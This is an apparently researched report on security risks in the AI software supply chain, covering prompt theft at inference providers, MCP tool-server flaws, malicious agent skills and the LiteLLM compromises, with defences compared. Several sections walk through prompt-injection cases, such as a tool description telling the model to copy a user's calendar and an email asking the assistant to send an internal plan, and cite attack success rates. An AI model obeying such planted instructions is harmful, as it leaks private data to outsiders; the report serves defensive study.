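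A spending cap protects the customer's money but can interrupt its service. Suppose the furniture shop sets a cap of $1,000 a day. In the $1 million case, charges rose by roughly $2,000 a minute. At that rate, a thief would reach the shop's cap in half a minute, and its assistant would be offline for the rest of the day. An hourly warning with no cap would leave the assistant running but could arrive after $125,000 of charges. The shop could reduce both problems by giving each program its own key and cap, so that a stolen test key can't shut down the assistant.

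### Prompts stolen from inference providers

Programmers sometimes paste passwords and keys into prompts when they ask for help with code, so thieves can look for them there. Between July and November 2026, the industrial security company Dragos sent about two million prompts to AI hosts, each containing a web link or a fake credential. Each link or credential was in only one prompt, so anyone who used it had obtained it from that prompt, as The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) explains.

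Attackers had been copying data inside three inference providers, at one of them since mid-July, and none of the providers knew until Dragos told them. The largest theft involved a couple of hundred fake Amazon keys that Dragos had sent to one provider, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The thief obtained every request from those periods, including some that the provider had rejected before any model ran. This suggests that the thief was copying traffic as it arrived, in which case stronger barriers around the models would not have helped.

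The thief tried some keys within hours and used them to make tens of thousands of calls to Amazon's cloud, searching for stored files and more secrets. Dragos thinks the thief almost certainly copied real customers' prompts too, because the same machines handled them. Its count of three providers is a minimum, since the test can't detect a thief who reads prompts but doesn't use the bait.

Some of the stolen prompts were sent with a setting called Zero Data Retention. The gateway company OpenRouter defines this as not routinely storing prompts or replies after processing, with an exception for suspected child abuse material. Even if a host follows this policy, an intruder can still copy prompts as they arrive.

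In November OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the Zero Data Retention label from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's version of a model. It said that nobody had breached its own systems. Reports differ on whether it named the providers. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named them. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves*, which cites OpenRouter's statement and the news site BleepingComputer, names Together AI, Phala and Novita and gives their explanations.

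| Provider | Its explanation | Control aimed at that failure |
|---|---|---|
| Together AI | An AI coding agent exposed a credential, and an outsider downloaded stored prompts from June and July | Deleting prompts after processing |
| Phala | An attacker compromised a server that handled DeepSeek requests on 21 and 22 October, possibly until 8 November | Decrypting prompts only inside protected hardware |
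| Novita | A configuration error sent some requests to the developer MiniMax's own service from 28 May to 11 November | Testing where requests really go |

Novita describes a mistake, not a theft, so the three providers that OpenRouter removed may not be the three that Dragos found compromised. A fourth provider, Atlas Cloud, withdrew its own models for testing after an incident involving another company. Together AI's presence matters because many organisations may depend on it indirectly, as Cen and colleagues' map suggests.

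Dragos also found that sellers on an AI marketplace could read prompts without breaking in. They offered models at the lowest prices, switched on logging and collected their customers' requests. One seller, using a home internet connection in France, took passwords from two prompts and manually tried to log in with them.

An unnamed Chinese AI laboratory fetched links from more than half of the test prompts sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked for no data collection or Zero Data Retention. An automatic scanner could have fetched the links, but people also seem to have read at least one stored prompt. Somebody posted the link from that prompt in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent it, and within two minutes three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened the link.

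OpenRouter plans to use Dragos's method permanently and to require checks before it restores the label to any endpoint. Customers can plant fake credentials too, or filter out text that looks like a key before a prompt leaves their network. Filtering takes little effort, but it misses a customer's medical history or an unusual password.

### Intrusions at a model hub

Customers of an inference provider mostly worry that someone will read their data, while people who download from a hub have more reason to worry about altered files. In July 2026, an intruder at Hugging Face gained access to some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

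Outsiders can check the finding about the models more easily than a host's assurance that nobody copied their data, because copying a file doesn't change it. Anyone who recorded a model's hash before July can compare it with the current file's hash and investigate any difference, although the developer may have published an update. The comparison doesn't help with a model first uploaded during the intrusion, because it has no earlier hash.

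## Plugins and tool servers

Unlike a published model file, which should stay the same, a tool server is meant to change as its operator adds features and fixes faults. Each update can alter what the model reads and what the server does, so a user may be using a tool that differs from the one they approved.

### One tool call, step by step

In MCP, the tool-server standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, the client is the part of an AI application that connects to tool servers. The client can start a local server as a program on the user's computer. This server runs with the user's permissions, and outsiders normally can't reach it over the network. The client can also connect to a remote server over the internet, and that server needs a way to check who is calling.

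When the furniture shop's assistant looks up an order, each step depends on something the shop has to trust.

| Step | What happens | What the shop trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting | The client and server agree on a version and exchange lists of features | The server belongs to the company the shop chose |
| Listing | The server sends a name, description and input format for each tool | The list matches what the tools do |
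| Reading | The client puts the descriptions into the model's prompt | The descriptions only explain how to use the tools |
| Choosing | The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs | Nothing in the prompt has misled the model |
| Acting | The server carries out the call with its own credentials | The server does only what the call asks, for someone entitled to ask |
| Returning | The client adds the result to the prompt | The result contains data and no instructions |

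The client can check the form of these messages, for example that an order number is a number, but not that a remote server looked up that order and did nothing else. The server may also be an impostor. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, describes registries that don't verify who registers a server, so an attacker can pick a name that resembles a trusted one.

### Instructions hidden in a tool's description

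Tool poisoning means putting instructions for the model into the description or output of a tool. The description of a weather tool might include an instruction to read the user's calendar first and copy it into a field called "note". A model that follows the instruction reads the calendar with another tool and sends the contents to the weather server, so the server doesn't need direct access to the calendar.

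*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) summarises an earlier test called MCPTox, which tried 1,312 malicious cases, written around 353 real tools, on 20 models. The attacks succeeded most often against OpenAI's o1-mini, at 72.8 per cent, and every model refused fewer than 3 per cent of them. An attack can also fail because the model misunderstands it, so a low refusal rate doesn't mean that nearly all the attacks worked. Both o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, are now well out of date.

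Huang and colleagues tested seven clients against four kinds of tool poisoning. Five of the seven did not check tool descriptions for suspicious text. Claude Desktop and Cline asked the user to approve calls and displayed every input, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long inputs. In one demonstration, stolen credentials were out of view unless the user scrolled.

They conclude that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model. Their experiment supports only the weaker claim that the client matters. Six of the seven clients ran the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results can't show how much difference another model would have made.

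### Servers that change after approval

A malicious operator can publish a harmless tool, wait for people to approve it and then make it harmful. Security researchers call this a rug pull. An attacker who takes over an honest operator's account can also make an approved tool harmful.

Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, measured how often servers change, using every entry in the official public MCP registry in August 2026. The registry listed 21,643 servers, of which 8,900 had published more than one version. Among those 8,900:

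- 51.1 per cent changed their description, software packages or network address between versions
- 40.6 per cent made at least one silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same while the meaning or destination changed
- 4.2 per cent, or 370 servers, moved to a different host under the same registry name

The protocol doesn't notify installed clients of such a move. Kraishan expects that most of the 370 moves were routine and doesn't claim that any was malicious. Many of the silent changes are probably harmless too, because any rewording of the description counts as one, and 36.4 per cent of the servers had reworded theirs.

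*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) reports less alarming results for the same registry. Bharti followed it for 89 days and found that 11.9 per cent of servers changed any part of their entry within 30 days. Three quarters made no changes during the study, and the most active 5 per cent made 61 per cent of all changes.

Much of the difference arises because Kraishan's percentages leave out servers with only one version, which had no earlier version to differ from. The 4,547 servers that changed in Kraishan's data make up 21 per cent of the whole registry, close to the 25 per cent that changed in Bharti's data, though the comparison is approximate because the two studies track slightly different fields. At least half of these 4,547 servers changed within a day of first appearing. A review at installation therefore goes out of date almost at once for a minority of servers,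 but for most servers its description of the registry entry stays accurate for months.

Neither study shows how often the text that reaches the model changes. For each server, the registry stores only a blurb of up to 100 characters, while the model reads the tool descriptions that the server sends when the client connects.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) compared the tool definitions in 604 installed releases of 39 server packages and found 1,197 cases in which a tool's permitted inputs changed from one release to the next. In 580 of these, every old call still worked, so a compatibility test would not have flagged the change. But 412 of the 580 allowed something new, and at least 76 added or widened an input that affects what the tool acts on, where it sends data or how it runs.

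Desktop Commander is a tool that runs commands on the user's computer. One update let the model choose the shell, the program that interprets those commands. A rule that blocks dangerous commands in one shell may not recognise them in another. Most of the riskiest changes came from a few packages, so counts of these changes show that they happen but not how common they are.

Ameur and colleagues also examined eight clients, development kits and scanners. None of the six whose behavior they could determine asked the user to approve a tool again when its inputs widened. The code editor VS Code, for instance, ties approval to the tool's name. One development kit can report that a tool has changed, but only if the developer switches that feature on.

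### Ordinary flaws in the server

A tool server can also have the same faults as any other program. Kraishan's scanner searched the code of 14,353 servers for 31 suspicious patterns, and flagged 15.2 per cent of the servers for at least one problem and 11.1 per cent for a serious one. Kraishan checked 294 of the findings by hand, 42 from each of seven classes, to measure the scanner's accuracy.

| Problem | Servers flagged | Findings that were correct | Corrected share of servers |
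|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper authentication | 9.57% | 71% | 6.83% |
| Dependencies with no fixed or verified version | 2.96% | 93% | 2.75% |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 71% | 0.95% |
| May run text from a call as a command | 1.06% | 17% | 0.18% |
| Broader permissions than necessary | 0.88% | 24% | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of secrets | 0.69% | 38% | 0.26% |
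| Passes a caller's token to another service | 0.68% | 79% | 0.54% |

The scanner was right in 56 per cent of the cases checked, a figure that gives rare and common problems equal weight. Weighted by the number of servers flagged in each class, the figure is about 68 per cent. After correction, roughly 7.6 per cent of servers have a serious problem. One person did all the checking, but they counted doubtful cases as scanner errors, and only 2 of 120 files that the scanner had passed contained a real problem.

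A server's popularity is a weak guide to its safety. The scanner flagged 7.5 per cent of the most popular tenth of servers for a serious problem, compared with 11.1 per cent overall. Servers with silent changes had nearly three times the odds of a serious finding. Kraishan suggests that careless maintenance may cause both the silent changes and the serious problems.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) tested running servers instead of source code. In July 2026 he gathered addresses from 11 sources, confirmed 640 live servers and audited 414 of them by sending requests and examining the replies. He filed 68 reportable vulnerabilities. In one case, a document search passed queries to a database without checking them, and the maintainer has since fixed the flaw.

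Some of the other evidence is less conclusive. Padilla reports that one server could reach an internal cloud service that supplies credentials, citing a reply that took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but a failed attempt that timed out could cause the same delay.

The two scans got different results for tool poisoning, with Kraishan's scanner finding none and Padilla's flagging 47 of 414 servers (11 per cent). Padilla hasn't measured how many of those flags are correct. His category also includes tools whose definitions changed without notice between two requests, and such changes may be harmless.

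Kraishan calculates that at most 0.027 per cent of servers contain obvious poisoning. This limit assumes that the scanner had access to the tool descriptions of all 14,353 servers, but it recovered descriptions from only 4,238 code repositories. The same calculation for those repositories gives a limit of about 0.09 per cent. Crude poisoning therefore looks rare in the registry, but the scan could have missed instructions that avoid the usual phrases.

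### Why the login figures disagree

Padilla found that 91.8 per cent of the audited servers lacked OAuth, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. Yet in Sohail's registry sample, 63 of the 76 servers that responded required authentication.

Part of the gap comes from the choice of servers. Most of Sohail's servers were behind one hosting company's login system, while Padilla tested only servers he could reach without a login. Applying his rule to Sohail's sample would leave only the seven open servers, none of which used OAuth.

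The two studies also measured different things, so a server that requires a fixed key counts as authenticated in Sohail's figures but as lacking OAuth in Padilla's. Padilla counted servers that required no credentials in only one run, and found 106 out of 464, or 23 per cent.

The best estimate of how many servers lack authentication comes from a larger study that included both open and protected servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used two internet search services to identify 7,973 live servers. Of these, 40.6 per cent had no authentication, 29.0 per cent used fixed tokens or keys and 30.5 per cent used OAuth. Most of the open servers sampled were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one exposed more than 5,000 of a company's internal customer records.

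A server can require a login and still have security flaws in how the login works. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. All 119 let client programs register automatically, and 96.6 per cent had a flaw in that registration, so the result may not apply to servers that register clients by hand.

MCP began as a way to connect programs on one computer, and its original rules did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. Later versions added detailed OAuth rules, but Padilla found that the standard tools for creating a server still produce an open one unless the developer adds a login. He and Kraishan both recommend requiring a login by default. A developer who wants an open test server would then have to change one setting, which is much less work than having thousands of developers secure their servers one by one.

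### What a server's token allows

Even when users must log in securely, a server can do whatever its own credentials allow. The furniture shop's order tool only needs to read one customer's order at a time, but its token may give it access to the whole database. If a customer's message leads the model to request someone else's order, the database accepts the token and returns the order. Security specialists use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is tricked into using its authority for the wrong person.

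Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 connected users to accounts on other companies' services. An attacker who exploits a flaw in such a server's login may get into those accounts without attacking the other companies.

### Two safe tools that leak together

Suppose an employee at the furniture shop asks an assistant to answer the morning's email. The assistant has a document tool that can read files in the shop's private folder but can't send anything, and a mail tool that can read and send messages but can't open files.

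Tools that work exactly as their developers intended can still leak internal documents when a model uses them together. For example, a stranger might email to ask whether a sofa comes in green, and end with an instruction for the assistant to include the plan for the staff picnic in its reply. If the model follows that instruction, it uses the document tool to get the plan and the mail tool to send it to the stranger.

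An AI system with a mail tool and a document tool can leak a private file. The leak requires text from an outsider, access to the file and a way to send data out. The mail tool provides the outsider's text and the way out, and the document tool provides the file. A reviewer who examines either tool alone won't find all three. The steps would be the same for a harmless picnic plan and a confidential customer list.

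Reviewing combinations of tools takes much more work than reviewing each tool alone. A firm with ten tools that read private data and five that can send data out has 15 tools but 50 pairs to review. Attackers may also design tools to work together. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) tested an attack in which one server leaves data for another to pick up and send.

### Malicious skills

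An agent skill is a package of written instructions, sometimes with code, that an AI agent uses to do a task. Wang (2026) explains in *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* that loading a skill adds its text to the agent's prompt, and that a malicious skill can then use the agent's access to files and networks. A skill's author can therefore carry out an attack through written instructions as well as code.

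In February 2026 Koi Security disclosed an attack campaign called ClawHavoc on ClawHub, the main marketplace for the personal assistant OpenClaw. Publishing a skill required only a GitHub account at least one week old. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the attackers imitated the names of popular skills and inflated download counts and ratings to push their own above the genuine ones. The malicious skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

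*ASTELD* (2026) gives successive counts of malicious skills. Koi Security first found 341 among 2,857, or 12 per cent. The security company Bitdefender later found at least 824 among more than 10,700, just under 8 per cent, and subsequent reports put the total at 1,184. The lower percentage doesn't show that the marketplace had become safer, because a different company did the second scan and the number of skills had nearly quadrupled. Reports attribute either 354 or 677 of the malicious skills to the largest publisher.

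The skills in the main campaign used fake error messages to get users to paste in a command that installed the malicious program. *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026) reports that 91 per cent of the malicious skills also contained instructions meant to manipulate the model.

Search rankings matter more when an agent installs skills for the user. By July, ClawHub had more than 56,000 skills, and users could install one by describing it to the assistant. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) explains that when the assistant can't determine which skill the user means, it searches ClawHub and takes the top result. An attacker who can fake popularity may therefore get a skill installed before anyone has seen which one was chosen.

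*Inside the Skill Market* (2026) reports that ClawHub now checks skills more thoroughly. ClawHub scans them with the malware service VirusTotal and Nvidia's skill scanner, SkillSpector. It also uses a language model to assess each skill's purpose, the scope of its instructions, how it installs, how it uses credentials and the privileges it requests. Another marketplace, SkillsMP, publishes no evaluation results for its skills.

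A malware scanner may miss a sentence that tells an agent to copy a key file, because the sentence contains no malicious code. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026), a study of disagreements among ClawHub's scanners, argues that checks must also cover what a skill is meant to do, what authority it has and where it sends data.

### Asking again when a tool changes

A client can defend against rug pulls by pinning a tool. The client stores a hash of the definition the user approved and, if the definition changes, blocks the tool until the user approves the new version. This protects against a poisoned description added later, but not against one that the user missed when first approving the tool.

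Pinning produces many questions about harmless updates. Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when a change lets the model enter something that the approved version didn't allow. They compared this rule with simpler ones in five staged attacks and counted how often each rule would have triggered a question about existing tools in the 604 releases.

| When the client asks again | Staged attacks blocked | Asks about a harmless new input | Questions across the releases |
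|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 of 5 | No | 0 |
| When old calls might stop working | 0 of 5 | No | 617 |
| When anything in the definition changes | 4 of 5 | Yes | 2,004 |
| When the inputs widen (SchemaCaps) | 4 of 5 | Yes | 645 |

In the fifth attack, the server changed its behavior but not the definition, so comparing definitions cannot detect the attack. A script that always followed the attacker's instructions replaced the model, so the results show what each rule stops once a model has been deceived, but not how often that happens.

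SchemaCaps generates about two thirds fewer approval questions than full pinning, but it ignores changes to descriptions, so it would miss a newly poisoned description. Full pinning generated 807 questions about changes to descriptions or titles alone. Adding those to SchemaCaps would raise its total from 645 to about 1,450 and remove much of the reduction. Over 21 months, full pinning averaged about 51 questions for each of the 39 packages, and SchemaCaps about 17. Ameur and colleagues haven't tested how carefully people would answer the questions, and they warn that even 645 would encourage automatic approval.

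Companies that scan the whole registry also have to decide what to check again. Bharti found that rechecking the 5 per cent of servers with the most past changes would catch only about 20 per cent of the known servers whose descriptions changed next. Rechecking an entry whenever the hash of its description changes works better and would require about 39 checks a day. Bharti adds occasional scans of the full registry to cover new servers.

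### Signed releases and sandboxes

Checking signatures could have exposed the altered extension in Cursor's marketplace, but as with model files, a valid signature doesn't show what a tool does.

A sandbox restricts what a program can do, such as which files it can open and which network addresses it can contact. Aun and colleagues tested Meta's sandbox for tool servers, MCPGuard-Dynamic, with a signed tool that sends documents to an outside service to extract their text. Hidden code in the tool kept material from earlier documents and added it to the next request to that service. The sandbox allowed the request because the service was on its approved list. It blocked another tool that tried to send data to an unapproved address.

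| Defence | Leaks to an unapproved address | Leaks inside an approved request | Harmless calls completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature and pinned publisher key | 3 of 3 trials | 3 of 3 trials | 6 of 6 |
| Network limits and labels on replies | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 |
| MCPGuard-Dynamic | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 6 of 6 |
| Germline execution | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 6 of 6 |

The last defence, germline execution, is Aun and colleagues' own. It starts each call in a fresh copy of the tool that has never held user data, gives that copy only the documents its destination may see, and deletes it after the call. Suppose a call involves an invoice and a salary sheet, and the outside service may see only the invoice. The copy that contacts the service never receives the salary sheet, so hidden code in that copy cannot leak the sheet.

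Aun and colleagues detected no leaks in 153 attack runs with this design, compared with leaks in 5.9 to 74.5 per cent of runs under the alternatives. An agent using a real language model completed all seven of its test tasks. Calls that needed only one copy of the tool took 10 to 49 milliseconds, which is hardly noticeable compared with the time a model takes to write an answer.

These are strong results, though the designers chose the attacks themselves. The firm has to label its documents and decide which destinations may see each one, and a wrong label can still cause a leak. The firm must also run the tool itself, so the design can't control a remote server that another company operates. The design also doesn't stop a tool from sending a harmful command to a permitted destination.

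### Limiting what a deceived model can do

With a narrow token that gave the document tool access only to the product catalogue, the model could still have requested the picnic plan but wouldn't have received it. A thief has less time to use a short-lived token. Since June 2025, the MCP rules have required servers to check that a token was meant for them, which makes it harder to reuse one server's token at another.

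Narrow tokens lead to more frequent logins and more failed tasks, such as when the assistant needs a delivery schedule from a folder it can't open. None of the studies here compared attack success and task completion between broad and narrow tokens, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Separating read access from write access is a sensible start, because many tools never need to change anything.

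Requiring approval for consequential actions lets a person stop a harmful one before it happens. If the assistant makes 200 calls a day and ten of them send something outside the shop, an employee asked to approve every call would soon click without reading. Ten requests are manageable if each shows the full recipient and message without sideways scrolling, but the employee might still approve a long reply about sofas without noticing the picnic plan near the end.

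Other designs prevent untrusted text from affecting which actions the assistant takes. A planning model receives only the employee's request and fixes the steps in advance: read each email, draft a reply and send it to the email's sender. A separate model reads the emails but can't call any tools, so its output can fill in the reply but can't add a step. The stranger's last line may still produce an odd sentence in the reply, but it can't make the assistant open the picnic plan.

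Two such systems, CaMeL and FIDES, also label the data that tools return and block it from reaching anyone not cleared to see it. They base the labels mainly on which tool replied and what it received in the current call. This fails if the tool has secretly kept data from an earlier call, and in one of Aun and colleagues' tests CaMeL labelled such a reply as public. Combining these systems with germline execution would address the problem, because germline execution tracks the data a tool keeps between calls and supplies labels that cover it.

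A fixed plan also makes the assistant less flexible. When a customer writes to cancel an order and ask for a refund, the email should affect what the assistant does next. The shop can build plans for cancellations, refunds and changes of address in advance, and let the email supply only the order number. For anything else, the assistant has to stop and ask an employee, which reduces the time it saves.

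## Orchestration frameworks and gateways

The orchestration layer enforces the fixed plans and approval requests that limit what a deceived model can do, so an intruder who controls the layer can switch them off. A gateway is at least as attractive a target, because it holds keys and readable traffic passes through it. Many orchestration tools also run code written by users or models, and an intruder can use the same feature to run their own.

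Developers often install this software without choosing it, because something else they want depends on it. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM, a free gateway and programming library. The count covers PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers install most of their software. Attackers can put malicious code into such a package before anyone installs it, or break into a copy that is already running. LiteLLM suffered the first kind of attack in March 2026 and apparently both kinds in October.

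### How a security scanner exposed LiteLLM

The March attack began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that searches software for known flaws. Many developers run it inside their build system, the automated process that tests and publishes new releases. A scanner has to read a lot, including settings and files that may contain passwords.

In late February, an attacker exploited a mistake in Trivy's build system and copied an access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials over a few days. During that time, the attacker could have used a token that still worked to steal the new secrets, according to Aqua's explanation quoted in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* (2026). On 19 March, a criminal group called TeamPCP published a version of Trivy that stole credentials from the machines it ran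 on. It then ran the genuine scan and gave normal results, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor*.

LiteLLM's build system also used the Trivy scanner. According to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, the build system installed the newest version of Trivy every time, without specifying a version or checking a hash. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), adds that all the build steps shared one environment, which also held the company's permanent credentials for publishing releases. The malicious version of Trivy could therefore read the publishing token, even though the scanner didn't need it.

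On 24 March the attackers used that token to upload LiteLLM version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 thirteen minutes later.

### Code that ran whenever Python started

In LiteLLM version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded the gateway. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file, which Python reads every time it starts. Such files mainly tell Python where to find other software, but they can also run code. After installing 1.82.8, a user could trigger the malware by running any Python program, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

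The malware collected passwords and keys from environment variables and files, including login keys for other machines, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys for model providers. It also tried to fetch secrets from Amazon's online secret store, according to an official advisory reproduced in full in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026). The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to a web domain with "litellm" in its name. It then installed a program disguised as a "System Telemetry Service", which checked for new instructions every 50 minutes.

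Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, discovered the attack by accident while testing a plugin for the coding tool Cursor that installed LiteLLM as a transitive dependency. The malicious startup file launched another Python process, which read the same file and launched another, until his machine was overwhelmed. Trend Micro thinks that without this bug the theft might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

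*Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* (2026), an article from Mozilla.ai, which offers a competing gateway, says the attackers targeted LiteLLM because it holds an organisation's model keys. Trend Micro doubts that the campaign was aimed specifically at AI software. TeamPCP had also attacked other security tools and packages, often with credentials stolen in the previous step. Once it had LiteLLM's publishing token, attacking LiteLLM's users took very little effort, so the attack would have been worthwhile even if the group had never considered what a gateway contains.

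### How long the releases were available

Published figures for the March attack differ by a factor of more than three for time and more than two for downloads.

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |

The first figure comes from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), and Willison (2026) gives the exact download count behind FutureSearch's headline. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) is the best source because PyPI distributed and blocked the files. It says the first report of malware arrived 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload. If the shorter times were right, PyPI would have blocked the releases before anyone reported them. The two download counts are compatible if FutureSearch counted only the first 46 minutes.

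Automated systems inflate these counts, as they do for model downloads, so the counts are a poor guide to the number of victims. In August, the security company Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The domain count is a better guide to how many organisations were affected, but a domain might also appear in a stolen file because a supplier or customer had an account on it.

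PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 per cent of LiteLLM installations at the time took whatever version was latest. The malicious releases averaged about 780 downloads a minute, or 46 per cent of LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute.

FutureSearch found that 88 per cent of the packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions. Package authors often allow a range of versions so that people can combine their packages with other software, but the developer of the finished application can still choose one exact version.

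### Clean source code and an unaffected container

A programmer who inspected LiteLLM's public source code on GitHub that day would have found nothing wrong. PyPI distributes files that a project uploads separately from its GitHub code, and the attackers used the stolen token to upload their own. Anyone who installed LiteLLM directly from its source code avoided the malware.

LiteLLM's official container image, which packages the gateway with the software it needs, was also unaffected. LiteLLM built the image with fixed versions of its dependencies and did not use the malicious PyPI releases. A company that built its own image that day with the latest LiteLLM release could still have included the malware.

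### Running software that strangers can reach

An attacker who can reach a running copy over the network may not need a malicious release. Yang and colleagues list orchestration platforms such as Langflow among the programs that people often leave open, along with vLLM and Ray, which spreads AI work across many machines. On an open inference server, a stranger can use expensive chips for free and may be able to copy or alter the models. An open workflow tool that lets users write code is more dangerous, because a stranger can use that ordinary feature to run commands on the machine.

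When critics objected that anyone who could reach Ray could run code on it, its maintainers replied that the software was meant for closed networks. Their reply is reasonable in part, because Ray is designed to run whatever code its users submit, and a login would not change what those users can do. But the maintainers assume that everyone who installs Ray knows it needs a closed network and can set one up, and that the network will stay closed. The intruder at Zeabur got onto an internal network through one customer's service and could have used any open Ray installation there.

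Requiring a login helps only if the login works. Four flaws in the notices that LiteLLM published between April and June 2026 show how much two copies of the same gateway can differ in exposure.

| Flaw in the gateway | What an attacker needed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| A way around one login method | A gateway with that method switched on, which it is not by default | 1.83.0 |
| Running commands through the MCP connection | A valid key for the gateway | 1.83.7 |
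| Passing commands to the database during the key check | Network access, apparently without a valid key | 1.83.7 |
| Reaching management pages with a false site name in the request | Network access and a particular configuration | 1.84.0 |

The third flaw was in the access check itself, so requiring a key would not have protected the gateway from it. For the fourth, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-388* (2026) advises operators who could not upgrade at once to limit network access or put another server in front of the gateway to check the site name. Limiting network access would have reduced the risk from all four flaws, even before anyone discovered them. It is less convenient for a company whose staff work from home or whose programs run with several cloud providers, because each person and program needs an approved route to the gateway.

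### The October compromise

On 21 October attackers published another malicious release of LiteLLM, version 1.107.0, although the project had rebuilt its release process after March. The changes listed in IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* include signed container images, a private repository for releases, and a publishing account tied to one office laptop. LiteLLM had also adopted trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts releases only from a named build process and gives that process a short-lived credential.

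The attackers apparently started with a gateway that LiteLLM ran for its own staff and had left open to the internet. The company found an unfamiliar user account on it and suspected that someone had exploited a recently patched flaw. The coding assistant Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in text that passes through the gateway, and the gateway's logs can record the token. LiteLLM believes the attackers took tokens belonging to three of its engineers from those logs.

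One of those engineers was an owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, so the attackers could use that engineer's token to turn off a protection and change the release process. They used a second engineer's account to approve the release and a third's to delete records of their actions. The altered process took its code from a lookalike repository, whose owner's name differed from the real one by one hyphen. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had temporarily widened its release permissions so that two engineers could send customers daily fixes.

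These details come from reports based on LiteLLM's first updates, some of which the company later called inaccurate or incomplete. LiteLLM has since confirmed the most important point, that its own release process "built, signed and published" the malware.

Several security firms spotted the malicious release within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), whereas in March PyPI received no report for over an hour. This release still stayed on PyPI for 1 hour 44 minutes. At March's download rate, removing it after six minutes would have limited it to about 4,700 downloads, so faster removal would achieve more than faster detection.

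This time the container images were malicious. They were available for about two and a half hours, and labels such as "latest" and "main-stable" pointed to them. A company that escaped in March by using the official image could have installed the malware in October if it followed one of those labels.

The October attackers clearly wanted access to AI models, whatever the motive in March. Their malware searched for login files belonging to Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor, and tried to read model providers' keys from the gateway's database. About four and a half hours after the first data left victims' systems, the attackers began testing stolen Amazon credentials and checking whether these gave access to AI models. Researchers at Wiz linked this testing to LLMjacking.

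### Managing the keys in a gateway

A company that uses a gateway can give each of its programs a separate gateway key and keep the model providers' keys out of those programs. If someone breaks into a furniture shop's web server, the shop can cancel that server's gateway key without changing its provider accounts. The drawback is that the gateway stores all the provider keys.

Moving those keys from a configuration file to a secret store protects them if the file leaks. It does much less against malware inside the gateway, because the gateway must be able to fetch the keys, and code running inside it can do the same. The March malware tried to fetch secrets this way with any Amazon credentials it found.

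Logs can become a second store of keys with weaker protection. In March, six days before the malicious releases, LiteLLM discovered that some custom request-checking filters could make the gateway log callers' keys in plain text. Administrators could read the keys in spending logs, and anyone with access to the company's monitoring system might see them too. The October tokens also came from logs. A gateway that records only the time, model and cost of each request avoids most of this risk. This leaves the operator with less information for investigating a wrong answer, so a reasonable compromise is to record full text only during an investigation and delete it soon afterwards.

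A company can also run separate gateways, for example one for customer service and another for programmers. An intruder who breaks into one gets only the keys stored there. The furniture shop's assistant needs perhaps one or two models, so its gateway doesn't need the programmers' keys. But if both gateways install the same malicious release, the attackers get both sets of keys.

### Which controls would have helped

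The table compares common controls with the two LiteLLM attacks and with exposed software.

| Control | What it would have stopped | What it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions with hashes | The unplanned Trivy update, and automatic installation of all three malicious LiteLLM releases | Installation by someone who deliberately chose a malicious release |
| Upgrades delayed by three days | Installation of all three LiteLLM releases | The Trivy update, if LiteLLM ran it five days after release |
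| Trusted publishing | The March upload with a stolen permanent token | The October release through LiteLLM's own build system |
| Isolated build steps | The scanner's access to the publishing token | Changes to the release process itself |
| Short-lived, narrow keys | Use of stolen keys hours later | Use of valid keys while the malware is running |
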